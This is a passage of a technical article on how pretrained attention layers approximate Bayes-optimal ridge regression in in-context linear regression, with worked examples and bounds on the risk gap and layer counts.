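# In-Context Ridge Regression by Pretrained Attention Layers, and Bounds on the Risk Gap

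## In-context regression, ridge regression and the risk gap

In-context learning is the ability of a pretrained model to solve a new problem from examples in its input, without changing its weights. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, and then one more French word, will often translate the last word correctly, even though it wasn't trained on that particular list. Most such models are transformers, which are neural networks that process a sequence of vectors (tokens) and move information between them through an operation called attention.

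In-context learning is easier to evaluate on regression than on language, where nobody can write down the best possible answer. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on random linear functions and got errors close to those of least squares. Later theory has followed two lines, both described in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026). One treats the pretrained transformer as an approximation to a Bayes rule, and the other treats it as an algorithm that runs on the context. Linear regression with Gaussian coefficients connects the two, because its Bayes rule is a familiar algorithm, ridge regression. The remaining question is how far a pretrained model falls short of ridge regression, and why.

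### The prompt and the tasks

A task is one regression problem, defined by a vector β of d coefficients that the model never receives. The model's prompt consists of a context of n example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from that task, followed by a query, which is a new input x whose label y is missing. In matrix formulas, X has the n context inputs as its rows and y is the column of their labels, so Xᵀy is the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ.

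Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, give the standard Gaussian version of the setting. It has three ingredients:

β ~ N(0, ψ²I),  x ~ N(0, H),  y = βᵀx + ε with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The prior variance ψ² sets the typical size of a coefficient, H is the d by d covariance matrix of the inputs, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. All pairs in one prompt share the same β, while inputs and noise are new for every pair. The part of a label that β explains has variance ψ² tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the input variances.

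Pretraining uses T such prompts, each with N examples and a query whose true label the trainer has kept. The weights θ of the model f minimise the average squared error on the queries,

(1/T) Σₜ (f_θ(Pₜ) − yₜ)².

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, work with the limit of this objective, an expectation over all possible prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues keep T finite. Wu and colleagues train only on the prediction for the query that follows all N examples. Garg and colleagues average the loss over every prefix of the sequence, as do Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, so their models are trained at every context length up to N rather than at N alone.

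After pretraining, the model is tested on new tasks. Each task has its own β drawn from the Gaussian prior, a context of length M, which may differ from N, and a query. The average risk of a predictor is its mean squared error over these draws.

### Ridge regression as the best possible predictor

Fix one prompt P. The coefficients are unknown, but the prior and the context labels together give them a posterior distribution, and so give one to the noiseless answer βᵀx. Write m(P) for the mean of that answer and s²(P) for its variance. For any guess a, split the error βᵀx − a into (βᵀx − m) + (m − a) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because βᵀx − m has posterior mean zero, which leaves

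E[(βᵀx − a)² | P] = s²(P) + (m(P) − a)².

The first term does not depend on a, and the second is zero when a = m(P). The posterior mean is therefore the Bayes predictor under squared loss, meaning it has the lowest average risk under the given distribution of tasks.

In the Gaussian model the posterior mean has a closed form. Bayes' rule makes the posterior density of β proportional to the likelihood times the prior,

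exp(−‖y − Xβ‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−‖β‖² / 2ψ²).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns this into ‖y − Xβ‖² + (σ²/ψ²)‖β‖², which is the ridge regression objective: the squared error on the context plus a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The expression is quadratic in β, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean sits at the minimum. Setting the gradient to zero gives

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,  λ = σ²/ψ²,

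with posterior covariance σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and prediction β̂ᵀx. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, reach the same estimator by another route. Coefficients and labels are jointly Gaussian, so the conditional mean must be linear in the labels, and matching the covariances fixes the matrix.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero more when the labels are noisier and less when the prior is wider. A claim that a model "does ridge regression" is incomplete without the penalty, because λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares and a wrong λ gives a worse predictor than the Bayes one. Papers also write the same penalty differently. Wu and colleagues divide everything by n, which turns λ into λ/n, and Raventós and colleagues set ψ² = 1, so their penalty is σ². The covariance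 H does not appear in the formula because the distribution of the inputs carries no information about β.

A case with d = 1 can be worked by hand. Let ψ² = 1 and σ² = 2, so λ = 2, and let the three examples be (1, 2), (2, 3) and (−1, −1). The estimate is Σxy / (Σx² + λ), and its posterior variance is σ² / (Σx² + λ).

| Examples used | Σx² | Σxy | Ridge slope | Posterior variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
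| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| and (2, 3) | 5 | 8 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| and (−1, −1) | 6 | 9 | 9/8 = 1.125 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Least squares on the same data gives a slope of 9/6 = 1.5. For the query x = 2, ridge regression predicts 2.25 and least squares predicts 3. The second example reduces the uncertainty most because its input is the largest. The values in the last column do not depend on the labels.

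### Attention over example pairs

A transformer has to produce this number from tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token z by three learned matrices to obtain a query vector q = W_Q z, a key vector k = W_K z and a value vector W_V z. (The query vector of attention and the query of the regression prompt share a name by accident.) At position i, softmax attention returns a weighted average of the value vectors,

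Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V zⱼ,  aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢᵀkⱼ/√dₖ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢᵀkᵣ/√dₖ),

where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. Zhao compares it to a memory lookup: the query vector is a request, each key an address and each value the stored content. The weights are positive and sum to one. The layer then adds the result to the token already at position i.

Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation, and divides by the context length instead:

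Σⱼ (qᵢᵀkⱼ / n) W_V zⱼ.

The output is now a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, and its average risk can be computed exactly. This is a real simplification, although *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention approaches linear attention as the prompt gets longer.

Zhang and colleagues lay out the prompt with one token per example pair. Each token has d + 1 entries, the input followed by its label, and the query token carries a 0 where its label should be:

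| | Example 1 | Example 2 | … | Example n | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (d entries) | x₁ | x₂ | … | xₙ | x |
| Label (1 entry) | y₁ | y₂ | … | yₙ | 0 |

The prediction ŷ is the layer's output in the position that held the 0. Garg and colleagues use a different layout, with inputs and labels as separate, alternating tokens, so the network must also match each label to its input.

With paired tokens, a few entries of the weight matrices do all the work. Suppose the last entry of each value vector is c·yⱼ for some number c, and the match between the query token and example j is xⱼᵀWx for some d by d matrix W. Wu and colleagues impose this form by fixing two blocks of the weights at zero. The sum over positions then becomes

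ŷ = (c/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼᵀWx = ⟨Γ(Xᵀy/n), x⟩,  Γ = cWᵀ.

The query token contributes nothing to its own prediction because its label entry is 0. Everything the layer has learned is in the d by d matrix Γ. Fixing the other two blocks at zero is a restriction, but there are reasons for it. Lu and colleagues argue from symmetry that the best value of one block should be about zero. They also note that, in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, both blocks stay at zero under gradient descent on the population risk if they start there. Lu and colleagues keep the other block in their own model, and it adds a term in the sum of the squared labels.

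The three-example context lets us compare linear and softmax attention on the same data. Its token matrix has the rows (1, 2, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1, 0). With W = 1, the match is the product of the two inputs, which is 2, 4 and −2 for the examples and 4 for the query token with itself. Linear attention multiplies the matches by the labels, adds 4 + 12 + 2 = 18, divides by 3 and returns 6Γ. The third example increases the sum because its match and label are both negative. Softmax attention (with dₖ = 1) gives the examples weights of about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.001. The remaining 0.47 goes to the query token, whose label entry is 0.

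The linear layer matches ridge regression here only if 6Γ = 2.25, or Γ = 0.375. If the context is instead (3, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the sum Σxy is still 9, so the layer still returns 6Γ. But Σx² rises to 14, which lowers the ridge slope to 9/16 and the ridge prediction at x = 2 to 1.125. Matching that prediction requires Γ = 0.1875. No single Γ works for both contexts, because ridge regression inverts a matrix it computes from each prompt, while one linear attention layer multiplies by a matrix fixed during pretraining.

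### Bayes gap and posterior variance

The formula for one prompt extends to all of them. Put the model's output f(P) in place of the guess a and average over prompts:

average risk of f = E[(f(P) − m(P))²] + E[s²(P)].

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, base their theory of in-context learning on this identity, averaged over context lengths. They call its two terms the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. They state the identity for bounded task functions, but the algebra needs only finite variances, so the identity also covers Gaussian linear tasks. It holds for any architecture and is exact under squared loss. Zhao's monograph has a looser version, in which prediction error is roughly statistical error plus algorithmic error, and Zhao says this is not a formal theorem.

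The posterior variance does not depend on f, so a larger network, a better optimiser or more pretraining prompts will not change it, and only a longer context can reduce it. For the linear model, it equals σ² times the expected trace of H(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. When H = I, this is the expected trace of the posterior covariance, the form used in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026). Each additional example adds a term xxᵀ to XᵀX, so the trace falls or stays the same, regardless of the labels.

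The Bayes gap, or risk gap, is the part of the model's risk that architecture and pretraining control. By the identity, it equals both the model's risk minus the risk of ridge regression and the mean squared distance between the two sets of predictions. The second form is convenient in experiments because it can be computed without true labels and is therefore free of their noise. Raventós and colleagues use it to measure how close their transformers come to ridge regression.

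Requiring a small risk gap at a given context length is stricter than requiring in-context learning as Zhang and colleagues define it. Their definition requires the error to fall to a stated level once the context is long enough. With H = I and Γ = I, the linear layer meets this definition with a level of zero, since Xᵀy/n converges to β, but at 20 examples it may still be far from ridge regression.

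Published risks are not directly comparable, because some papers score a prediction against the observed label y and others against the noiseless value βᵀx. The noise in the query's label is independent of the prompt, so the risk measured against y is larger by σ². This difference cancels in the risk gap but not in ratios of risks. Even two accounts of the same work can differ in which target they use. Lu and colleagues score against y, while Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, describes the test on new tasks as a comparison with the noiseless value. Papers also use the same symbols for different quantities.

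| | Context length | Pretraining prompts | Distinct tasks in pretraining | Noise variance | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | N (M at inference) | T | T, one per prompt | σ² | y |
| Lu and colleagues | ℓ | n | k | ρ | y |
| Raventós and colleagues | K | steps × batch size | M | σ² | y |
| Wakayama and Suzuki | p | N | a new function per prompt (T counts task families) | σ_ε² | noiseless value |

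From here on, we use the notation of Wu and colleagues, with K for the number of distinct tasks in a finite pool.

### Where the gap comes from

Let f* be the architecture with the best weights it could have, and f̂ the model that pretraining actually delivers. Adding and subtracting the risk R(f*) splits the gap:

R(f̂) − R(ridge) = [R(f*) − R(ridge)] + [R(f̂) − R(f*)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which depends only on the architecture, so no amount of data removes it. The two contexts that required different values of Γ are an example of this error. The second bracket is the pretraining error, which comes from learning the weights from T prompts instead of infinitely many. Wakayama and Suzuki bound both errors for a simplified transformer.

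The gap has a further part when the prompts at inference differ from those in pretraining, in length (M instead of N) or in distribution. Ridge regression adjusts to a new length or a new H because it recomputes XᵀX from the prompt, and it needs a new penalty only if σ²/ψ² changes. A fixed Γ does not adjust, so a model with no pretraining error on its old prompts can have a large gap on the new ones.

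The last source is a finite task pool. In some experiments the pretraining prompts reuse K fixed coefficient vectors β₁, …, β_K, with new inputs and noise each time. Letey notes that when T is well below K, most prompts still have a task of their own, but when T is above K, some must share one. The Bayes predictor for such a pool is a weighted average of the K vectors rather than ridge regression. The weight on βₖ is proportional to exp(−‖y − Xβₖ‖²/2σ²), so vectors that fit the context well dominate. A model that minimised its pretraining loss perfectly would reproduce this average, and so would have a positive gap to ridge regression on fresh Gaussian tasks. Any statement about the Bayes gap therefore has to specify the distribution of tasks.

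### The running example

To make later bounds concrete, we use d = 10, H = I, ψ² = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, with pretraining contexts of N = 20 or N = 200 examples. The noiseless part of a label has variance ψ² tr(H) = 1, so always predicting zero has a risk of 1 against the noiseless part and 1.25 against the full label y. The ridge penalty is λ = 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

Lu and colleagues give a formula for the risk of ridge regression in high dimension that fits this scaling, in which ψ² = 1/d. With α = n/d, the posterior variance is about (σ²/α)·μ, where μ solves

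1/μ = 1/(1 + μ/α) + σ²/α.

For 20 examples, α = 2 and μ ≈ 1.40, which gives a posterior variance of about 0.175. For 200 examples, α = 20 and μ ≈ 1.04, which gives about 0.013. Measured against y, the two risks are 0.425 and 0.263. These values are approximate because there are only ten dimensions.

The two context lengths also differ in how much the matrix inverse affects the prediction. With 20 examples, large-dimension theory predicts that the eigenvalues of XᵀX range from about 2 to nearly 60. A penalty of 2.5 then shrinks the weakest directions by more than half and barely affects the strongest. With 200 examples, the predicted range is about 120 to 300, and the penalty has little effect in any direction. The choice of score matters more with 200 examples, where a Bayes gap of 0.013 would double the risk measured against the noiseless value but raise the risk measured against y by only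 5 per cent.

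## Building ridge regression from attention layers

One linear attention layer multiplies Xᵀy/n by a fixed matrix Γ, so it cannot match ridge regression on every context. A stack of layers can come as close as desired on a wide range of contexts. The proofs start from an algorithm that computes the ridge estimate and give explicit weight matrices with which each layer carries out one step of it. The approximation error of any such construction is an upper bound on the error of the best weights for that architecture.

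### One layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent starts from a guess w for the coefficients and repeatedly moves it against the gradient of a loss. The squared loss on the context is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)²,

and its gradient is (1/n) Σⱼ (wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼ. At w = 0 this is just −Xᵀy/n. One step of size η from zero therefore gives w₁ = ηXᵀy/n and the prediction

w₁ᵀx = (η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼᵀx.

This is the linear attention formula with Γ = ηI. A general Γ gives a preconditioned step, which moves further in some directions than in others.

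In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proved a version in which one layer updates every token at once. Suppose each token attends to the whole context and the value vectors carry −ηyⱼ. The label entry of token i then becomes

yᵢ − (η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼᵀxᵢ = yᵢ − w₁ᵀxᵢ,

which is the residual, the part of the label that w₁ does not explain. A second copy of the layer sums the residuals times the inputs, and that sum is the gradient step at w₁. The stack never stores w itself, only what remains of the labels. The query's label entry starts at 0 and equals −wᵀx after any number of layers, so a change of sign gives the prediction. From the second layer on, this entry is no longer 0, and the query token has to stay out of the keys and values.

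The layers converge to ridge regression only if each step includes the penalty. Without it, they converge to least squares, as in the context (1, 2), (2, 3), (−1, −1). With η = 0.375, the value of Γ that fits this context, the first layer gives the ridge slope of 1.125. The second layer uses the residuals, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.125, to raise the slope to about 1.41, and further layers take it to the least squares slope of 1.5. Stopping early works like a penalty, but the right moment to stop differs between contexts.

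### Adding the penalty

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, built a network that does this. Dividing the ridge objective by 2N changes a gradient step to

w ← w − (η/N) Σⱼ (wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼ − (ηλ/N)w,

with λ = σ²/ψ² as before. (Bai and colleagues write λ for what is λ/N here.) Each token now carries its input and label, a copy of the current estimate w, a constant 1, and a flag that distinguishes context tokens from the query. The attention weights are ReLU(match) divided by the number of tokens, where ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), instead of a softmax. Each layer has three heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel and whose outputs the layer adds together:

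| Head | Weight on token j | Value added to the slot for w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU((wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)/2) | −2ηxⱼ |
| 2 | ReLU((yⱼ − wᵀxⱼ)/2) | +2ηxⱼ |
| 3 | 1 | −(ηλ/N)w |

The first two heads handle positive and negative residuals. Together they contribute exactly −η(wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼ for each example. A factor of (N+1)/N in their values corrects for the query token in the average. The flag makes the query token's match negative in these two heads, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The third head shrinks w towards zero. A final layer with two heads computes wᵀx and writes it where the query's label is missing. The network needs only attention layers. The exactness is specific to squared loss. For logistic regression, the number of heads in the corresponding theorem grows roughly as 1/ε² for a prediction error of ε.

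The match now contains w, which earlier layers computed from the prompt, so the update depends on XᵀXw and not only on Xᵀy. This is how fixed weights can adapt to the context. Take again the two contexts that no single Γ could serve, with λ = 2 and a step size of η = 3/16:

| Layers | Slope for (1, 2), (2, 3), (−1, −1) | Slope for (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.563 |
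| 3 | 0.984 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 1.055 | 0.563 |
| Ridge regression | 1.125 | 0.563 |

After one layer, the slopes are still equal. The second layer introduces Σx², which differs between the contexts, so it raises one slope and leaves the other unchanged. After that, the remaining error in the first context halves with every layer.

### How many layers are enough

The general result of Bai and colleagues, their Theorem 4, has conditions on the prompt. All eigenvalues of XᵀX/N must lie between two numbers s_min and s_max, the ridge estimate β̂ must have length at most B_w/2, and every input must have length at most Bₓ. The labels must be bounded too, although their bound affects only the size of the weights. Define the condition number

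κ = (s_max + λ/N) / (s_min + λ/N).

For any ε below BₓB_w/2, there is then a single set of weights with at most three heads per layer and

⌈2κ log(BₓB_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1

layers whose prediction is within ε of ridge regression on every prompt that meets the conditions. The brackets mean rounding up, and the extra layer is the one that writes the prediction.

The logarithm appears because the error falls geometrically. Subtracting β̂ from both sides of the gradient step gives

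w_{t+1} − β̂ = (I − η(XᵀX/N + (λ/N)I)) (w_t − β̂).

The proof uses the step size η = 1/(s_max + λ/N), so the matrix on the right multiplies the error in every direction by a number between 0 and 1 − 1/κ. Bai and colleagues use a looser textbook bound, which says that the distance after t steps is at most exp(−t/(2κ)) times its starting value. The distance starts at no more than B_w/2, so 2κ log(BₓB_w/(2ε)) steps reduce it to at most ε/Bₓ. Multiplying this by the query's length, which is at most Bₓ, gives at most ε.

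The running example uses BₓB_w/(2ε) = 100, which limits the error to 1 per cent of BₓB_w/2, the largest prediction the bounds allow. With an input of typical length √10 and an estimate of length 1, the error would be about 0.03. Its square would be about 0.001, which is small compared with the posterior variance of 0.013 at N = 200. The typical smallest and largest eigenvalues of XᵀX/N are (1 ± √(d/N))², and the matching penalty is λ/N = σ²/(ψ²N).

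| | N = 200 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| s_min | 0.603 | 0.086 |
| s_max | 1.497 | 2.914 |
| λ/N | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| κ | 2.45 | 14.42 |
| 2κ log 100 | 22.6 | 132.8 |
| Layers | 24 | 134 |

The shorter context needs more layers because its inputs cover some directions poorly, and gradient descent is slow in those directions. Many contexts of 20 examples will have a smallest eigenvalue below 0.086, and the layer count of 134 does not apply to them. Setting s_min = 0 removes that restriction and raises the count to 225. Even then, the ridge penalty keeps κ finite, whereas κ would be infinite for least squares.

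The weights are specific to one context length because the third head has the value λ/N built in. Weights made for 20 examples apply a total penalty of 25 when the context has 200 examples, ten times the correct 2.5.

### From prediction error to risk

Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, so Theorem 4 doesn't directly give an average risk. Bai and colleagues choose bounds that only rare prompts violate, and clip the output to limit the error on those prompts. This gives their Corollary 6, for H = I and ψ² = 1/d, the scaling of the running example. If N is at least d/10 and at least a constant times log(1/ε), some transformer with O(log(1/ε)) layers has an average risk within ε of the Bayes risk. Their loss is half the squared error, so in the units used here the risk gap is at most 2ε.

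The approximation error can therefore be made as small as desired by adding layers, even with fewer examples than dimensions. However, the hidden constant is large because the proof uses s_max = 25 and, at N = 20, s_min = 0 to cover unusual contexts. In the running example, this gives κ = 201, and the same accuracy as before requires about 1,850 layers. A companion result, Corollary 5, uses λ = 0 and at least about d examples. It gives an excess risk of order dσ²/N over the best linear predictor, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't require the labels to follow a linear model.

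### Other routes to the ridge estimate

Gradient descent is only one way to solve the ridge equations. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave a construction that updates the matrix inverse directly. Each new example adds xxᵀ to a matrix A whose inverse is already known, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

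In the one-dimensional example with λ = 2, the inverse starts at 1/2 and becomes 1/3, 1/7 and 1/8 as the three examples arrive. Multiplying these values by σ² = 2 gives the posterior variances found earlier. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers can make the first update, and note that stacking such groups of layers gives the rest. The number of updates equals the number of examples, regardless of the eigenvalues. However, each token must hold a d by d matrix, so the hidden size grows as d² instead of d. Bai and colleagues point out that this construction comes without an explicit error bound.

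Newton's method improves an approximate inverse Z of A = XᵀX/N + (λ/N)I by replacing it with 2Z − ZAZ. Each step squares the error matrix I − ZA, which doubles the number of correct digits. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, credit Fu and colleagues (2024) with the link between transformers and Newton-type iterations. A Newton step multiplies matrices that depend on the prompt, so it takes more computation than a gradient step.

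A smaller change is to let the layers transform the inputs as well as the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues call this curvature correction. Replacing every x, including the query, by x − 0.2(XᵀX/n)x shrinks the inputs along the directions with large eigenvalues. For a typical context of 20 examples, this lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue from 34 to about 9, so least squares converges much faster. For ridge regression, the transformation would also change the effect of the penalty.

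The number of steps for the running example, at the same accuracy as before and without the layer that writes the prediction, differs widely between methods:

| Method | N = 200 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, as counted in Theorem 4 | 23 | 133 |
| Gradient descent, same step size, error factor 1 − 1/κ | 9 | 65 |
| Gradient descent, best fixed step size | 6 | 34 |
| Newton's method, starting from Z = I/(s_max + λ/N) | 4 | 7 |
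| Sherman–Morrison updates | 200 | 20 |

More than half of the count in Theorem 4 comes from the looser bound. The Newton and Sherman–Morrison rows list the number of algorithm steps, and one step can take several layers.

Bai and colleagues use identical layers everywhere except the last, so their network can be made deeper without adding weights. A looped transformer, which applies the same layer many times, could run it with the weights of two layers and could use more passes for harder contexts.

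The loop can also run through the prompt. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analyse a linear attention layer that outputs an estimate of β instead of a label. At inference the model appends this estimate to the prompt as a new token and runs again, so each generated token is one more step. Pretraining fits a single step, in which a learned d by d matrix A takes the place of the step size. With H = I, the error after t steps is

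β − w_t = (I − A·XᵀX/N)ᵗ β.

Their inference labels have no noise, so the target is β itself, not a ridge estimate. The effect of longer reasoning depends on the number of pretraining tasks per dimension. Above a threshold, the error falls exponentially with t if the context has more examples than dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, it levels off above zero because the context does not determine β. Below the threshold, the learned A is so inaccurate that the error grows at every step in some directions, and longer reasoning makes the estimate worse. With the signal and noise variances of the running example, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.97 tasks per dimension for N = 20 and 1.07 for N = 200. For d = 10, that is roughly 20 and 11 tasks, although the formula is exact only in high dimension. Hand-set weights avoid this failure because their step size keeps the iteration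 stable for every allowed prompt. With noisy labels, the same iteration would converge to least squares because it has no penalty.

Most of these constructions replace the softmax with something simpler, but Yan and colleagues keep it for kernel ridge regression, a related problem in which the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities K(xⱼ, x) between the query and the examples. With the Gaussian similarity exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2v²), softmax attention can produce the matrix of similarities with each row rescaled to sum to one. An iterative solver can use this matrix directly, while small feed-forward networks do the remaining arithmetic within each token. If the penalty grows in proportion to N, the depth needed for an error of ε is O(log(1/ε)). If the penalty is fixed, as it is when the noise level is fixed, the depth bound grows to O(N log(N/ε)). In the linear example, by contrast, a longer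 context needed fewer layers because the number of dimensions stays at ten and more examples bring the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N closer together.

Instead of stacking more layers, one can design a layer that solves the ridge problem itself, as in MesaNet (2025) and related architectures. Such a layer needs only XᵀX and Xᵀy, which are running sums over the context, to solve a d by d linear system for the query. With the correct penalty, one such layer has no approximation error in the Gaussian model beyond the solver's tolerance.

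### Choosing among several penalties

So far the noise level σ, and therefore the ridge penalty, has been known. If σ varies between prompts, no fixed penalty is right for all of them. When σ takes one of J values, the Bayes predictor is a weighted average of J ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the prompt in a complicated way.

Bai and colleagues avoid computing those weights. Their network splits the context in two, runs ridge regression with all J penalties in parallel on the first part, and measures each resulting predictor's squared error on the second. Three more layers combine the predictors whose error is close to the lowest. The full network needs O(log(1/ε)) layers and O(J) heads. For large N and d, its risk is within O((log J / N)^{1/3}) of the Bayes risk. This rate is slow. With two noise levels and 200 examples, the expression is about 0.15, ignoring the constant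 factor, which is more than ten times the posterior variance in the running example.

They also trained transformers on such mixtures, with d = 20, ψ² = 1/20 and noise levels of σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The matching penalties, 0.2 and 5, are far enough apart that using the wrong one is a serious error. A single model with the GPT-2 architecture (a standard softmax transformer) nearly matched ridge regression with the correct penalty at both noise levels, for every context length up to 40. With 20 examples, no ridge regression with one fixed penalty did as well at both levels. Models trained at only one noise level were close to optimal at that level and worse at the other. A second version with ReLU attention, trained on four noise levels, gave similar results at 0.1 and 0.5.

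The experiment shows that a trained model can adjust its shrinkage to the noise in the prompt, but not that it does so by splitting the context and comparing errors. A network that approximated the Bayes weights would do at least as well on the same test.

### Existence and training

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Akyürek and colleagues make this point about their own results, which bound the size needed to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Bai and colleagues add a bound for pretraining on finitely many prompts, but it applies to the weights with the lowest pretraining loss among all those allowed, which gradient-based training may not reach.

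Trained transformers can come close to the best ridge predictor with far fewer layers than Theorem 4 gives, so the theorem's layer counts do not establish how deep a trained model has to be. In the tests of Bai and colleagues with d = 20 and 20 examples, 12 layers were enough. For typical eigenvalues in that setting and an error of 1 per cent, the theorem gives 158 layers at σ = 0.5 and 3,695 at σ = 0.1. Part of the difference arises because the theorem controls the error on every allowed prompt, while the average risk can be near its minimum with a few directions still far from converged. The trained networks also had feed-forward layers and could use different weights in each layer. Their low risk is therefore compatible with a faster algorithm than gradient descent, or with one that nobody has written down.

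The evidence that training produces a constructed solution is strongest for the smallest model. Von Oswald and colleagues doubted that training would produce the weights that Akyürek and colleagues constructed, which need several successive layers for one gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression tasks, its weights matched their own one-step construction, apart from a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged.

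## What one pretrained linear attention layer computes

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer and found that it computes one gradient step. For Gaussian tasks, both this step and the layer's risk have exact formulas. The layer's approximation error is its risk minus the risk of ridge regression.

### The best fixed matrix

Write u = Xᵀy/N for the vector that the layer extracts from the context, and A = XᵀX/N for the sample covariance of the context inputs. The layer predicts xᵀΓu, so in effect it estimates β by Γu. The query x is independent of the context and has covariance H, which makes the risk against the noiseless value

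E[(xᵀΓu − xᵀβ)²] = tr(H · E[(Γu − β)(Γu − β)ᵀ]).

This is a quadratic function of Γ. Expanding it takes two averages over prompts:

E[βuᵀ] = ψ²H,  S = E[uuᵀ] = ψ²E[A²] + (σ²/N)H.

The first holds because u = Aβ + Xᵀε/N and A has mean H. For the second, E[A²] is larger than H² because A varies from context to context. Pairs of different examples contribute H² each, an example paired with itself contributes tr(H)H + 2H², and adding up all N² pairs gives

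E[A²] = ((N+1)/N)H² + (tr(H)/N)H.

Setting the derivative of the risk to zero gives ΓS = ψ²H, and therefore

Γ* = ψ²HS⁻¹ = ( ((tr H + σ²/ψ²)/N) I + ((N+1)/N) H )⁻¹.

This is Theorem 3.1 of Wu and colleagues. The minimiser Γ* is unique, and the risk of any other Γ is higher by exactly tr(H(Γ − Γ*)S(Γ − Γ*)ᵀ). The same expression later gives the excess risk of a Γ learned from finitely many tasks.

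The pretrained layer therefore takes one preconditioned gradient step from zero, with Γ* as the preconditioner. As the context grows, Γ* approaches H⁻¹ and the step approaches a Newton step, which reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step. When H = I, Γ* = N/(N + d + 1 + λ) · I, with λ = σ²/ψ² as before. In the running example, the factor multiplying I is 20/33.5 ≈ 0.597 for 20 examples and 200/213.5 ≈ 0.937 for 200.

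### Averaging before inverting

In the same notation, the ridge estimate is (A + (λ/N)I)⁻¹u. It depends on the covariance of the current context, whereas Γ* depends only on H, N and the two variances.

The two formulas are closely related. Γ* is the regression of β on u over all prompts, E[βuᵀ] E[uuᵀ]⁻¹. Now take both averages with the context inputs X held fixed. They become ψ²A and ψ²A² + (σ²/N)A, and (if A is invertible) the same expression gives

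ψ²A(ψ²A² + (σ²/N)A)⁻¹ = (A + (λ/N)I)⁻¹,

which is the ridge matrix. Ridge regression inverts after looking at the inputs, while pretraining averages over all possible inputs first and inverts once.

The order matters because A is random. Rearranging the formula for Γ* shows what the early averaging costs:

(Γ*)⁻¹ = H + (λ/N)I + (1/N)(tr(H)I + H).

The first two terms are what ridge regression would use if A were always equal to H. The third accounts for the variation of A around H and remains even if the labels have no noise. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues derived the noiseless formula in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). They describe the trace term as a regulariser that matters most when the context is short and the inputs have high variance.

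Omitting the third term would substantially increase the risk when the context is short. With 20 examples, it would raise the multiple from 0.597 to 0.889 and the risk from 0.403 to 0.546. Γ* also differs from the average of the matrices that ridge regression applies to different contexts. By the large-dimension formula, that average is about 1.40 times the identity, and a layer that used it would have a risk of about 1.5, worse than always predicting zero.

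We can see why the best multiple is so small by looking at one direction at a time. If we ignore label noise, then in a direction where A has eigenvalue s, the component of u is s times the component of β. Ridge regression returns s/(s + λ/N) times the component of β, and the layer returns 0.597s or 0.937s times it. The table uses typical values of the smallest and largest eigenvalues in the running example.

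| | Weakest direction, N = 20 | Strongest direction, N = 20 | Weakest direction, N = 200 | Strongest direction, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of A | 0.086 | 2.914 | 0.603 | 1.497 |
| Fraction of β returned by ridge | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fraction of β returned by the layer | 0.05 | 1.74 | 0.56 | 1.40 |

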